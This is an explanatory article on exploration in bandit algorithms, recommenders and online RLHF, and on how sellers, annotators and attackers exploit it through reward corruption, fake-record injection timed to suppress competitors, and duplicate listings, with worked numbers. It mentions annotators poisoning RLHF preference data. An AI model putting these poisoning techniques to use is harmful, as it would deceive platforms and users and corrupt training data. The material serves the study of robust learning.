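# How Strategic Actors Exploit Exploration in Learning Systems

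## Why learning systems explore and who can exploit it

An online shop can show only a handful of its thousands of products at the top of its page. Two thousand visitors have seen one of its kettles, so the shop has a fair estimate of how often people click on it. A seller listed another kettle this morning, and the shop has no data on it yet. The familiar kettle is the safer choice for the next visitor, but if the shop always makes the safer choice, it will never show anyone the new kettle and so never learn whether it is better.

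*Exploration* means choosing an option to learn about it, even though another looks better on current evidence. *Exploitation* means choosing whatever looks best now. Most systems that learn from the results of their own choices need some of both. News sites explore when they try out headlines, as do doctors when they test treatments in a trial. Exploration also gives attention to untested material and lets a few early reactions determine much of what the system does later. Anyone who supplies the material or the reactions has a reason to learn how the system chooses and to act on that knowledge.

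### How a system without exploration gets stuck

The standard model of the shop's problem is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which an algorithm has K options, called *arms*, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and observes only that arm's reward, a number between 0 and 1. An investor who buys one stock can still look up how all the others performed, but the shop can't observe whether customers would have clicked on a kettle it didn't show them.

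*Regret* measures how much reward the algorithm loses by not always picking the best arm. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a) is the average reward of arm a, then regret after T rounds is μ*·T minus the sum of μ(a) over the arms the algorithm picked in those rounds. For example, if 12% of visitors would click on the best kettle and a shop shows 10,000 visitors one that draws 9%, the shop's regret is 300 clicks.

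The obvious greedy rule, which tries every arm once and then always picks the arm with the best average so far, can settle permanently on a worse arm. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a small example. One arm always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better by 1/4 a round on average. With probability 1/4, its single trial gives 0. The greedy rule then picks the steady arm in every later round, because that arm's average stays at 1/2 and the better arm is never tried again. The resulting loss is about 250 over 1,000 rounds and keeps growing at the same rate. This happens because the system sees only the reward of the arm it picks. If every round revealed the rewards of both arms, the greedy rule would soon correct itself.

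More trials at the start make the accident rarer but don't rule it out, because the best arm can still do badly in its trials while a worse arm does well. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that expected regret still grows in proportion to T when any fixed number of initial trials is followed by purely greedy choices. To avoid this, the number of trials has to grow with T.

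A greedy rule can still do well when there are many arms, because it gets a kind of "free" exploration, according to *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021). It drops arms that perform poorly and tries others, and among very many arms at least one good one is likely to remain. This helps a system that only needs a good option, but it does little for an option that had an unlucky start, which a 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, described as "starved of data".

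Large commercial systems get stuck in much the same way. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking model behind the YouTube Music homepage, which trains continuously on the past four weeks of logged behaviour. Listeners click on songs they already know at a high rate, so the model ranks those songs highly. Listeners then see and play them again, which adds more of the same to the next batch of training data. A song released yesterday has no such record and gets a low default score, even when it comes from an artist the listener follows. Over time, the system loses the ability to evaluate songs it has not shown. Ranganathan and colleagues also point out that statistically correcting the old data is no substitute for showing listeners new songs, because even a perfectly corrected model may still rank new releases too low when the evidence in their favour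 does not exist yet.

### Three rules for exploring

The simplest remedy is *epsilon-greedy*. With a small probability ε, the algorithm picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the best average so far. With ε at 0.1 and ten listings, each listing gets about 100 out of 10,000 visits from the random picks alone, however badly it performs. The rule's weakness is that it keeps sending visits to arms it could have ruled out long ago.

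*UCB*, short for upper confidence bound, directs exploration to where the data are thin. The algorithm adds to each arm's average a bonus for uncertainty and picks the arm with the highest sum. In the version that Slivkins presents, the bonus is √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the arm. Suppose the shop plans for T = 10,000 visits, the reward is a click, and the new kettle has had a slow start:

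| | Showings | Clicks | Average | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kettle | 2,000 | 240 | 0.120 | 0.096 | 0.216 |
| New kettle | 50 | 3 | 0.060 | 0.607 | 0.667 |

The new kettle has half the average click rate but a much higher sum, so the shop shows it. The sum is roughly the highest click rate still consistent with the evidence, not a forecast, and fifty showings rule out very little. If 6% of visitors keep clicking on the new kettle, its sum falls below 0.216 only after about 758 showings in all. A mediocre product therefore gets about 700 more showings because the shop is unsure about it.

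In exchange, the shop gets a much better guarantee. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on regret over T rounds grows as T to the power 2/3 for a well-tuned epsilon-greedy rule and as the square root of T for UCB. For a million rounds, these terms are 10,000 and 1,000.

*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, explores at random, guided by past results. For each arm, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the arm's true success rate. Each round, it draws one number from every distribution, picks the arm with the highest draw, observes success or failure, and updates that arm's distribution. Draws for a well-tested arm fall close to its average, while draws for a barely tested arm vary widely and are occasionally the highest.

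How often a learning system tries a new arm depends heavily on the distribution the arm starts with. The usual default treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives an unseen item a 50% chance of success. In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work on the game platform Roblox, where real rates are far lower. They simulated five arms with success rates from 5% to 9%, then added a deliberately weak one at 1%. A number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.09 about 91% of the time, so the weak newcomer should take roughly nine showings in ten until the system next updates its counts. Updates came every 10,000 showings in the simulation and often take two to eight hours in production. Starting the newcomer from a distribution that beats the incumbent only 1% of the time raised total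 reward by 9.5%. Because the simulation added only a weak newcomer, that figure doesn't account for good newcomers that a cautious setting would be slow to find.

### Exploration in other kinds of system

A recommender faces a *cold start* when it has little or no interaction data on a new item or user. A common response is a *new-item boost*, extra exposure that lets the system learn how people react to the item. The boost can simply multiply the score of anything released in the past few days. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate approach from Google, in which new items compete only with each other in a separate stream of traffic. A model predicts how much exposure each item needs before the main recommender will start showing it. Items with poor prospects still get some exposure, in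 case the prediction is wrong.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a game. Rewards can be so rare that random moves never reach one, so designers add a *novelty bonus*, a reward for reaching unfamiliar or unpredictable states.

*Active learning* explores by selecting which examples people should label, since labels cost money and most examples would teach the system little. The system chooses examples using a score called an *acquisition function*. The survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) lists the traditional ones. Some give high scores to examples the system is uncertain about, such as those whose two most probable labels are almost equally likely. With such a function, a spam filter that gives one message a 51% chance of being spam and another a 99% chance would send the 51% message to a person. Other functions measure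 how much an example differs from those already labelled.

Language models add a case in which the system writes its own options. Here, reinforcement learning from human feedback (*RLHF*) means all training on people's judgements of a model's answers. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes an online form in which developers fit a reward model to past judgements, train the language model to score well on it, sample new pairs of answers from the updated model, have people mark the better answer in each pair, and start again. The two answers have to differ, or the choice between them carries no information. Always taking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) would produce the same answer twice, so *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) draws each token from the five most probable.

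*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats such randomness as passive exploration, which works poorly when good answers rarely turn up by chance. It adds a UCB-style bonus for comparisons unlike those people have already judged. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) applies the bandit model more literally. The candidate answers to a prompt are the arms, and the algorithm chooses which two to have annotated.

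### Three points of entry

A learning system that explores needs a supply of candidates, a rule for choosing which to try, and a result to learn from, whether the candidates are kettles or chatbot answers. An outsider can influence each of these.

In some learning systems, outsiders supply the options to be explored. Sellers list products, creators upload songs and videos, and model developers enter language models in public arenas, where visitors compare answers from different models. Where entry is easy, a participant can enter several copies of one option to collect exploration several times, which is called *replication*. In the UCB example, a seller who lists the slow kettle twice can collect about 758 showings for each copy, because the algorithm counts trials separately for each listing and does not detect that both are the same kettle. Active learning is often even more open, since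 the pool of unlabelled examples may include text or images that anyone could have posted.

Learning systems are more likely to try candidates that are new, uncertain or unfamiliar, and a supplier often has some control over these properties. A creator chooses the release date, and the author of a web page can word it to be hard for a classifier to categorize. Suppliers can also have an interest in reducing uncertainty. *Guiding the Recommender* (2026) describes how a recommender stops showing new content once its upper confidence bound drops below the threshold for selection, possibly before the content has had a fair trial. It proposes that creators buy advertising impressions where the system's click predictions are least certain, so that the estimate settles sooner and the content survives. The creator then pays to steer the platform's learning, using real viewers and real content. A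 model in training can also influence what it explores, because it generates the answers that people judge.

**What feedback the trial returns.** Customers supply feedback by clicking or not clicking, and *annotators*, people who label examples or compare answers, usually supply it for pay. Fake users, accounts that someone runs to imitate customers, can supply it too. A few false reactions have the most effect where data are scarce. Ten fake visitors who see the new kettle and click on it raise its click rate from 6% (3 clicks in 50 showings) to almost 22% (13 in 60). The same ten would raise the familiar kettle's rate from 12.0% to 12.4%. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who alters rewards before they reach the algorithm. They proved that the total alteration needed to make the algorithm pick the attacker's chosen arm in almost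 every round grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

### Adaptation and sabotage

A *strategic actor* is anyone who adapts their behaviour to the learning rule for private gain. Most probably intend no harm, and many are ordinary users. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, give the example of a Facebook user who skips an interesting post for fear that one click will bring many similar ones. Uber drivers have likewise changed which rides they accept and cancel in response to the company's algorithm. In a survey attached to a laboratory experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that around 47% of participants clearly reported adapting their behaviour in this way on platforms they use. Another 28% said they did not, and the remaining answers were ambiguous.

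Such behaviour can help the platform for a while if its interests and the user's are close enough, because it reveals information the platform would otherwise miss, but it does damage later. In the model that Cen and colleagues analyse, data from strategic users depend on the algorithm the platform used when collecting them, so they don't reliably show how the same people would behave under a different one. As a result, giving the platform a richer set of models of its users can leave it worse off, even though this normally improves its predictions.

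A saboteur wants the system to go wrong, and usually tries to achieve this by *poisoning*, which means corrupting a system's behaviour through the data it learns from. An annotator who marks harmful answers as good so that the model will learn to produce them is a saboteur, while one who always prefers the longer answer to finish the job faster is adapting to the pay scheme. The two may leave very similar records. Some cases fall in between. For example, a seller who pays for fake clicks wants more sales and doesn't mean to harm the shop, but the clicks still poison the data its system learns from.

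The right remedy still depends on the motive. Cen and colleagues propose algorithms that give users no reason to game them, for example by letting people choose among several algorithms or by adding ways for them to tell the platform what they want. That could work on the Facebook user but not on a saboteur, who isn't seeking better recommendations.

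## Steering a bandit by corrupting or faking feedback

Jun and colleagues found that a saboteur can make a bandit algorithm favour a bad arm with little tampering, even though the deception has to last as long as the algorithm runs and genuine rewards keep arriving. This is possible because a good bandit algorithm soon stops trying arms that look bad, and an arm that it doesn't try produces no evidence in its favour.

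In each round, the attacker sees which arm the algorithm picked and the resulting reward, and may change the reward before the algorithm receives it. A large recommender offers places to do this because separate programs choose what to show, match clicks to what people saw, and update the choice rule. The attacker wants the algorithm to pick one particular arm, the *target*, even though another arm is better. The attack succeeds if the sum of the absolute changes to rewards and the number of rounds spent on other arms both become vanishing fractions of the total number of rounds, T, as T grows.

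### Why it pays to lower the other arms

Suppose visitors click on the familiar kettle 12% of the time and on the slow new one 6% of the time, and the attacker wants the shop to show the slow one. If the attacker knows both rates, it can subtract 0.07 from every reward for the familiar kettle and leave the slow kettle's rewards alone. The algorithm then receives rewards that average 0.05 for the familiar kettle and 0.06 for the slow one. The slow kettle now appears to be the best arm, so a good algorithm will settle on it.

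The attacker alters the feedback by 0.07 each time the algorithm shows the familiar kettle, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. A good algorithm keeps its regret below C·log T for some constant C. In the altered problem, showing the familiar kettle adds 0.01 to regret each time, so the algorithm can show it at most 100·C·log T times. The attacker's changes therefore total at most 7·C·log T. The attacker has to intervene less often against an algorithm that is better at avoiding inferior arms.

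Adding 0.07 to the slow kettle's rewards would produce the same ranking but require far more total corruption. In a successful attack, the shop shows the slow kettle on almost every visit, so the attacker would have to alter the reward almost every time. The total corruption would be about 700 over 10,000 visits and would grow in proportion to the number of visits.

A real attacker doesn't know the arms' true average rewards. A crude workaround is to subtract the same fixed amount from every arm's rewards except the target's, which works only if that amount exceeds the largest gap between the target's average and another arm's. When Jun and colleagues simulated two arms whose averages differed by 1, subtracting 1.2 was enough, but subtracting 0.8 was not.

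Their main attack on epsilon-greedy avoids the guess. Whenever the algorithm tries another arm, the attacker lowers that reward just enough to keep the arm's recorded average below the target's by a margin of 2β(N), where N is the number of times the algorithm has tried the target and

β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) · ln(π²KN²/3δ) ).

Here σ measures how noisy the rewards are, K is the number of arms, and δ is the risk of failure the attacker accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of each arm's genuine rewards stays within β of its true value in every round. The margin therefore protects the attacker against a run of bad luck on the target, and shrinks as the learner tries the target more often.

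### Sparse exploration lowers the price

Under epsilon-greedy, the attacker controls which arm has the highest recorded average, but not which arms the algorithm picks at random. Many versions explore less over time. If the probability of exploring in round t is 1/t, the probabilities for 10,000 rounds add up to about 9.8. So the algorithm explores about ten times, and with two arms it tries the non-target arm in about five of those rounds. In all the remaining rounds, it picks the target because that arm has the higher recorded average.

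The simulation in Jun and colleagues used this schedule, with two arms whose averages differed by 0.1 and noise of 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds, the algorithm picked the target 6 times without the attack and 9,994 times with it. Under attack it tried the better arm only six times, close to the calculated five. The first correction is the largest. After one trial of the target, the margin is about 0.67, so the attacker cuts the better arm's first reward by about 0.77 on average to cover both the margin and the 0.1 gap between the arms. After 1,000 trials, the margin is about 0.04. A large early cut also keeps the better arm's average down, so some later trials need no correction.

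Now suppose the algorithm explores at a constant rate of 0.1. The attacker still wins most rounds, but has to deal with a hundred times as many trials of the other arm:

| Two arms, 10,000 rounds | Exploration rate 1/t | Constant rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory rounds | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| Exploratory picks of the other arm | about 5 | about 500 |
| Picks of the target under attack | about 9,995 | about 9,500 |
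| Reward to remove, at 0.1 a pick and without the margin | about 0.5 | about 50 |

Over 100,000 rounds, the number of picks the attacker must corrupt rises from about 5 to about 6 when exploration shrinks on a schedule, and from 500 to 5,000 when the exploration rate is constant. At the constant rate, the total corruption grows in proportion to time, so the attack doesn't meet the definition of success even though the learner still picks the target in 95% of rounds. For any exploration schedule, the epsilon-greedy theorem's bound on total corruption rises with the sum of all the exploration probabilities divided by the number of arms.

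The extra protection also hurts the learner when no attacker is present. The constant exploration rate wastes about 500 rounds on the worse arm and loses about 50 in reward, exactly the amount it would force an attacker to remove. It doesn't stop the attack either, because every non-exploratory round still goes to the target. Still, the result shows that exploration can make manipulation harder as well as easier. It gives outsiders an opening when they supply the options, but when they corrupt the rewards, it also produces evidence that they have to suppress.

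Similar reasoning holds when rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round within fixed limits, the setting Ma and Zhou (2023) studied in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*. If the algorithm's regret over T rounds grows as T to the power α, and the target's reward always stays some fixed distance above the worst possible value, their attack changes rewards by a total of at most a constant times T to the power α. Leaving out constants, that is 10,000 over a million rounds when α is 2/3 and 1,000 when α is 1/2, so the attacker needs less total change against an algorithm with a better regret rate. They also proved that no attack designed to work on every algorithm with a given regret rate can succeed on all of them with a total change of lower order. In a simulation with a million rounds, Exp3, a standard algorithm for this setting, chose the inferior target 1.5% of the time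 when left alone and 98.5% of the time under attack. The attacker changed rewards by about 0.015 a round on average.

### UCB and algorithms the attacker doesn't know

UCB doesn't pick arms at random, so an attacker can predict when it will return to an arm. In the version Jun and colleagues attacked, an arm's bonus is 3σ√(ln t / n), where t is the current round and n is the number of times the arm has been tried. The attacker pushes the arm's average below the target's by the safety margin plus a chosen amount Δ₀. The algorithm returns to the arm only when the arm's bonus has grown enough to make up the difference, which limits the arm to about 9σ² ln T / Δ₀² trials over T rounds.

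A few large cuts early can therefore replace many small ones. With noise of 0.1, an arm that UCB has tried twice has a bonus of about 0.85 after ten million rounds. If the arm's average is below the target's by more than that, UCB never tries it again in those rounds. In the simulation, UCB picked the target in all but 2 of ten million rounds under attack, and in 156 rounds without the attack. An attacker who knows T in advance can choose Δ₀ so that the total amount subtracted grows only with the square root of log T, which is less than the total from always subtracting the true gap.

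Such tailoring requires knowing which algorithm the victim uses. Liu and Shroff's *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) describes an attack that works without this knowledge. The attacker keeps a private record of the true rewards. Each time the algorithm picks an arm other than the target, the attacker estimates how far that arm's average exceeds the target's, adds β for each of the two arms, and subtracts the total from the reward. With high probability, the amount subtracted exceeds the true gap in every round. Any algorithm whose regret grows logarithmically must then settle on the target, whatever its rule for exploring, and the sum of the subtractions over all rounds again grows with log T.

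In simulations with two arms and 100,000 rounds, the general attack needed slightly more corruption than the tailored one against epsilon-greedy and far more against UCB. Liu and Shroff explain that epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling quickly settle on the arm that appears best, while UCB keeps exploring the other. The general attack lowers the reward again each time UCB returns to that arm and doesn't exploit the fact that one large cut can keep UCB away for a long time.

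The theorem covers every algorithm with logarithmic regret, so Liu and Shroff concluded that no good bandit algorithm is immune to attack. Their conclusion applies to an attacker who sees each choice before deciding how to change the reward. The corruption-tolerant algorithms discussed in a later section assume a weaker attacker.

Some systems store a day's results and update overnight, which gives an attacker time to work out the smallest change to the stored rewards that would make the system choose a target arm. Liu and Shroff simulated this with five arms, a target worse than all the others, and 1,000 stored rounds. All 1,000 trials of the attack succeeded. The changes were less than 10% of the overall size of the stored rewards for epsilon-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB. UCB probably needed the smallest changes because it already gives rarely tried arms a large bonus.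 Changes of this size ensure only that the system chooses the target first after the update.

### Adding fake records to genuine ones

All these attackers can rewrite genuine feedback, and most can set a reward to any value. In the kettle example, subtracting 0.07 turns a click into 0.93 and no click into −0.07, but a click log can only hold 0 or 1. Someone outside a restaurant app can't overwrite feedback from thousands of real diners either, but they can open fake accounts and post ratings.

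In Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, the attacker can add fake records but can't alter genuine ones. Each fake record names an arm and gives a reward within the legal range, such as a click or no click, or one to five stars. The learner treats the record as genuine, so it updates the arm's average and adds one to both the arm's count and the round counter. The attacker can add a record for any arm at any time, whereas the attacker in Jun and colleagues' model can alter only the reward of the arm the algorithm has just picked. The attacker aims to limit both the number of fake records and the total distance between the fake rewards and the true averages of the arms they describe.

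The attack works because UCB's bonus grows slowly for an arm that isn't being pulled. Suppose the attacker has lowered an arm's average to the target's average minus 2β minus 3σδ₀, where the attacker chooses δ₀. As before, the term 2β allows for later bad luck on the target. UCB can pull the arm again only when the arm's bonus, 3σ√(ln t / n), exceeds 3σδ₀. That requires ln t to exceed n·δ₀², so the arm isn't pulled again until at least round e^(n·δ₀²). This result, the *suppression lemma*, holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

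With δ₀ at 0.2 and 346 records for the arm, the exponent is 346 × 0.04 = 13.84, and e^13.84 is slightly more than a million. The algorithm does not choose the arm for about a million rounds, however good the arm is. Another 58 records would make that ten million. Each fake record lowers the arm's average and, because it counts towards n, shrinks the bonus that might get the arm chosen again.

Suppose the rewards are clicks, the target arm averages 0.7, a better arm averages 0.8 over 346 records, and the two terms to subtract add up to 0.5. The attacker then has to lower the better arm's average to 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Adding 1,038 fake records without a click does this, since 346 × 0.8 / 1,384 = 0.2. The fakes outnumber the arm's genuine records three to one, but the attacker needs only about a thousand of them for an effect that lasts well beyond a million rounds.

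*Simultaneous injection* does this for every arm except the target. The attacker waits until an arm has ln T / δ₀² records, which is 346 for a million rounds, and then adds all the fakes for that arm at once. Instead of giving every fake the lowest reward, the attacker can use a more natural-looking mixture with a low enough average, but this takes more fakes.

A sudden flood of bad ratings may set off an alarm, so Zeng and colleagues also designed *periodic bounded injection*. The attacker injects at most a fixed number of fakes in each batch, then waits before sending another batch to the same arm. The attacker calculates the wait from the arm's average, its count and the current round so that the algorithm shouldn't return to the arm between batches. The total number of fakes has the same upper bound as before, which grows with log T.

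Both methods require the target's average to be far enough above the lowest possible reward that the attacker can push the other arms' averages below it using rewards within the allowed range. The theorems assume that the target's true average exceeds the lowest possible reward by at least 3β(1) + 3σδ₀. With ten arms, σ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and δ₀ = 0.2, that gap would have to be about 5.7, which is impossible for clicks because their rewards range from 0 to 1. Zeng and colleagues point out that, in practice, it is enough for the target's recorded average to exceed the lowest reward by a sufficient margin at the moment of injection, when β is much smaller. The theorems as stated therefore don't cover the click-like experiments by Zeng and colleagues, and support for the attack in such systems comes from the suppression lemma and the simulations.

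### Results on synthetic and film data

In the main experiment, Zeng and colleagues used ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and reduced the ratings to liked or not liked. The target was the least popular film. UCB chose among the films for a million rounds in each of 20 simulations. Both forms of injection made UCB pick the target 99.68% of the time. UCB picked each of the other nine films 346 times before the first fake feedback was injected for it, and never afterwards. Those 3,114 picks account for nearly all of the remaining 0.32%.

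The attack's success depended on its timing. When the same number of fake rewards per film arrived at random moments, UCB picked the target only 0.02% of the time. By a random moment, the leading film has probably collected many thousands of genuine ratings, so a thousand fake low ones hardly change its average.

A synthetic test of Thompson sampling used ten arms with average rewards from 0.45 to 0.9. Over a million rounds, an average of fewer than 18 fake records made the algorithm pick the worst arm 99.99% of the time. The genuine rewards varied very little, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For an item that half its viewers click on, the standard deviation is 0.5, so this result is a poor guide to how many fake records an attack on click data would need.

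The method extends to any algorithm that returns only a limited number of times to an arm whose average stays below another's. For epsilon-greedy, that number is the arm's share of the scheduled exploration plus an allowance for chance. Each exploratory trial adds a genuine reward that the attacker must outweigh with fakes. If that takes three fakes per genuine reward, the attacker needs 1,500 extra fakes for the 500 exploratory trials in the constant-rate example, but only 15 for the 5 trials under the 1/t schedule. Sparse exploration therefore helps both attackers who can alter records and those who can only add them.

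### When the target is the worst item on the scale

Pushing other arms down fails when the target's average is close to the lowest possible reward, because fake records within the allowed reward range can't bring a competitor's average below it. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026), deals with this case. The attacker plants fake records in the algorithm's starting log and can do nothing after launch.

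The attacker now has to raise the target's ratings as well as lower its competitors'. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the attacker wants to hold the target's average at ρ. Genuine bad feedback lowers that average once the algorithm is running, so the attacker needs about ρ·T perfect ratings to maintain it for T rounds. For each competitor, the attacker also needs about 9σ² ln T / ρ² records at the lowest reward to keep the competitor's bonus below ρ. A higher ρ requires more perfect ratings for the target but fewer low records for each competitor.

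For ten arms, noise of 0.5 and a million rounds, the attack needs the fewest records when ρ is about 0.08. The attacker then plants about 82,000 perfect ratings for the target and 4,600 zeros for each of nine competitors, for a total of about 124,000 records. In the earlier example, where the target averaged 0.7, the attacker would have needed about 9,300 fakes in total for nine competitors. Zeng and colleagues proved that, over long enough runs, no attack of this kind can make UCB choose such a target in every round with appreciably fewer records, and that any attack that uses this few puts about two thirds of them on the target.

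Against epsilon-greedy, their attack splits its fake records equally between praising the target arm and suppressing the others, because adding records can't stop scheduled exploration. The number of fake records grows with the square root of the total scheduled exploration, so here too the attacker needs fewer when exploration is sparse.

In the film experiment, the attack targeted the film with the lowest share of positive ratings, 11 out of 669. UCB then chose that film in every round after launch. A comparison attack only lowered competing films' rewards and kept them within the legal range. Under that attack, UCB still chose other films in nearly half of the one million rounds.

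This brings the theory closer to what sellers do. Zeng and colleagues cite research that found Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunding their purchases in return for five-star reviews. Most earlier attacks on bandits instead made competing arms look worse. Paid praise comes up again in the next section, where arms inflate their own rewards.

### What the simulations leave out

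None of the victims in these simulations checks its data. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) studies a learner that tests whether all the rewards recorded for an arm could have come from one unchanging source. The learner puts a range of ±β around the arm's average at each time step and raises an alarm if the ranges have no value in common. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, this test detected Jun and colleagues' attack with high probability. Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that passes the test, but against UCB and epsilon-greedy it works only if the first reward of the first arm tried is not too far above the target arm's true average.

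The same test would catch the simultaneous injection described above. With ten arms and noise of 0.5, 346 records averaging 0.8 put the arm's true average between about 0.64 and 0.96. After the 1,038 fakes, the range is about 0.11 to 0.29. But the test would also give a shop false alarms, because real products change. For example, a faulty batch of kettles can produce a sudden run of genuine bad ratings.

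Simultaneous injection also requires the attacker to know the exact count and average for every arm, the noise level, the algorithm's formula and the number of rounds. Published ratings reveal part of this, but outsiders rarely see click data. The film experiments used real ratings only to set each film's success rate, and included no actual viewers or personal recommendations. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores user identities and methods that learn from similar users.

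In the simulations, an arm gets genuine feedback only when the algorithm picks it. Real customers also find products through search, advertisements and friends, and they keep rating an item after the recommender has dropped it. Zeng and colleagues note that if such ratings arrive at a steady rate, the attacker may need to add fakes at a steady rate too, so their total would no longer grow logarithmically. Old records may also expire, whereas the suppression lemma assumes that the learner keeps the fakes permanently. The YouTube Music model described earlier trains on the past four weeks of behaviour, so any fakes would drop out of its data after a month.

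The simulated arms also start with little or no data, which is when fake feedback works best. Most competing products in an established shop already have more data than that, so well-known products are hard to push down, but new ones are still vulnerable. In the UCB example from the previous section, about 370 fake visits without a click would bring the new kettle's sum below the familiar one's and interrupt its trial, whether or not real customers would have liked it.

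## When the options are run by people who want to be chosen

A seller who pays for praise can usually change only what the platform learns about their own product. That gives the seller much less power than the outside attacker studied by Jun and colleagues, who could alter the rewards of every arm. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, worked out how much damage such a seller can do. In their model, each arm has an owner who wants the algorithm to pick it as often as possible. One of their examples is a restaurant that offers discounts or free dishes to win diners back. Each time the algorithm picks an arm, the owner can change the reward before the algorithm sees it, but each owner's total changes can't exceed a fixed budget.

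Regret is then at most of order max(B, K ln T), where B is the combined budget of all the arms except the best one, and K and T are again the numbers of arms and rounds. The second term is the regret that comes from learning which arm is best, even without manipulation. The bound holds for UCB, Thompson sampling and an epsilon-greedy rule that explores less over time, however the owners use their budgets.

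### Praising oneself and running down rivals

Suppose 6% of visitors click on the slow kettle and 12% on the familiar one. At launch, the slow kettle's owner buys clicks from 60 visitors who would otherwise have moved on. After n showings, the slow kettle's recorded click rate is about 0.06 + 60/n, which stays above 0.12 until n reaches 1,000. The shop then goes back to the familiar kettle, apart from its normal exploration. It has lost an average of 0.06 clicks on each of the 1,000 showings, or 60 in total, the same number the owner bought.

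Each further showing adds genuine evidence that the owner must outweigh, so the owner would need to buy 600 clicks to get ten thousand showings. Making the familiar kettle look worse, as in Jun and colleagues' attack, is far cheaper because the owner pays only on the rare occasions when the shop still shows that kettle.

The guarantee therefore fails if anyone can lower the best arm's rewards. Feng and colleagues point out that a single attacker who controls all the other arms but can't touch the best one faces the same limit as the separate owners. For a marketplace, this suggests that a fake complaint about one of its strongest products is more dangerous than a fake review praising a weak one.

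Under UCB, an owner's *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the other owners do, is to spend the whole budget the first time the algorithm picks the arm. The early showings that result use up the arm's bonus for uncertainty while rivals still have theirs, but the proof shows that the gain always outweighs this loss. Where ratings have a ceiling, such as five stars, the owner raises every early rating to the maximum until the budget runs out. When there is one inferior arm and its owner spends this way, regret is at least half the budget minus a term that grows with ln T. Feng and colleagues could not establish whether spending everything at once is also best against epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling.

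In their simulations of three arms over 10,000 rounds, regret rose roughly linearly with the combined budget under all three algorithms, and Thompson sampling did best. Also giving the best arm a budget made little difference.

The weak point of the bound is its assumption that the budget, B, is fixed. In the kettle example, each extra showing requires 0.06 bought clicks and brings in 0.06 genuine ones. If a genuine click earns more than a bought one costs, the scheme pays for itself and the owner can continue indefinitely. B then grows in proportion to T, and the bound is no longer useful.

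Dong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations*, extended the analysis to learners that choose several arms at a time, as a shop does when it shows several products. Their version of UCB needs to know the largest budget any owner has, B_max, because it adds B_max divided by the arm's number of trials to each arm's score. Regret is of order m·(log T + B_max), where m is the number of arms. Feng and colleagues' UCB rule uses only the average of the reported rewards, which already includes the spending, although Dong, Li and colleagues describe it as needing to know what each arm has spent so far.

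All this assumes that owners want to be picked. Owners who profit by delivering less pose a different problem. In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017), each arm receives a private reward when the algorithm picks it and decides how much to pass on, much as a contractor decides how much of a fee to spend on the job. For any algorithm that guarantees low regret when rewards can change arbitrarily, there are cases where the arms can settle into behaviour that none would gain much by changing, while the platform's average reward per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows.

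### Ten copies of one kettle

A seller can also list the same product several times, so that UCB gives each copy the full bonus for uncertainty. This tactic, called replication, doesn't require manipulating the feedback.

Suppose two sellers join a new shop that will have 10,000 visits. The honest seller lists a kettle that 12% of visitors click on, and the other lists one that 6% click on. UCB shows the listing with the highest sum of click rate and bonus, and each showing shrinks that listing's bonus, so the sums stay roughly level over time. With one listing each, the honest seller gets about 8,400 showings and the other about 1,600. If the second seller lists their kettle ten times, each copy gets about 790 showings and the better kettle gets only about 2,100.

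| Rule and listings | Honest seller's showings | Other seller's showings | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, one listing each | 8,400 | 1,600 | 100 |
| UCB, ten copies of the worse kettle | 2,100 | 7,900 | 470 |
| Pick a seller at random, ten copies | 5,000 | 5,000 | 300 |
| Pick the seller by UCB, then the listing, ten copies | 8,400 | 1,600 | 100 |

Shin, Lee and Ok (2021), in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, proved that under UCB1, the standard version of UCB, a seller can raise expected earnings by adding more copies, whatever the other sellers do and without knowing how good any product is. Nothing in the algorithm therefore limits the number of copies. Once there are around T/ln T inferior listings, where T is the number of visits, the shop may still be trying them out when the visits run out. For 10,000 visits, that is about 1,100 listings.

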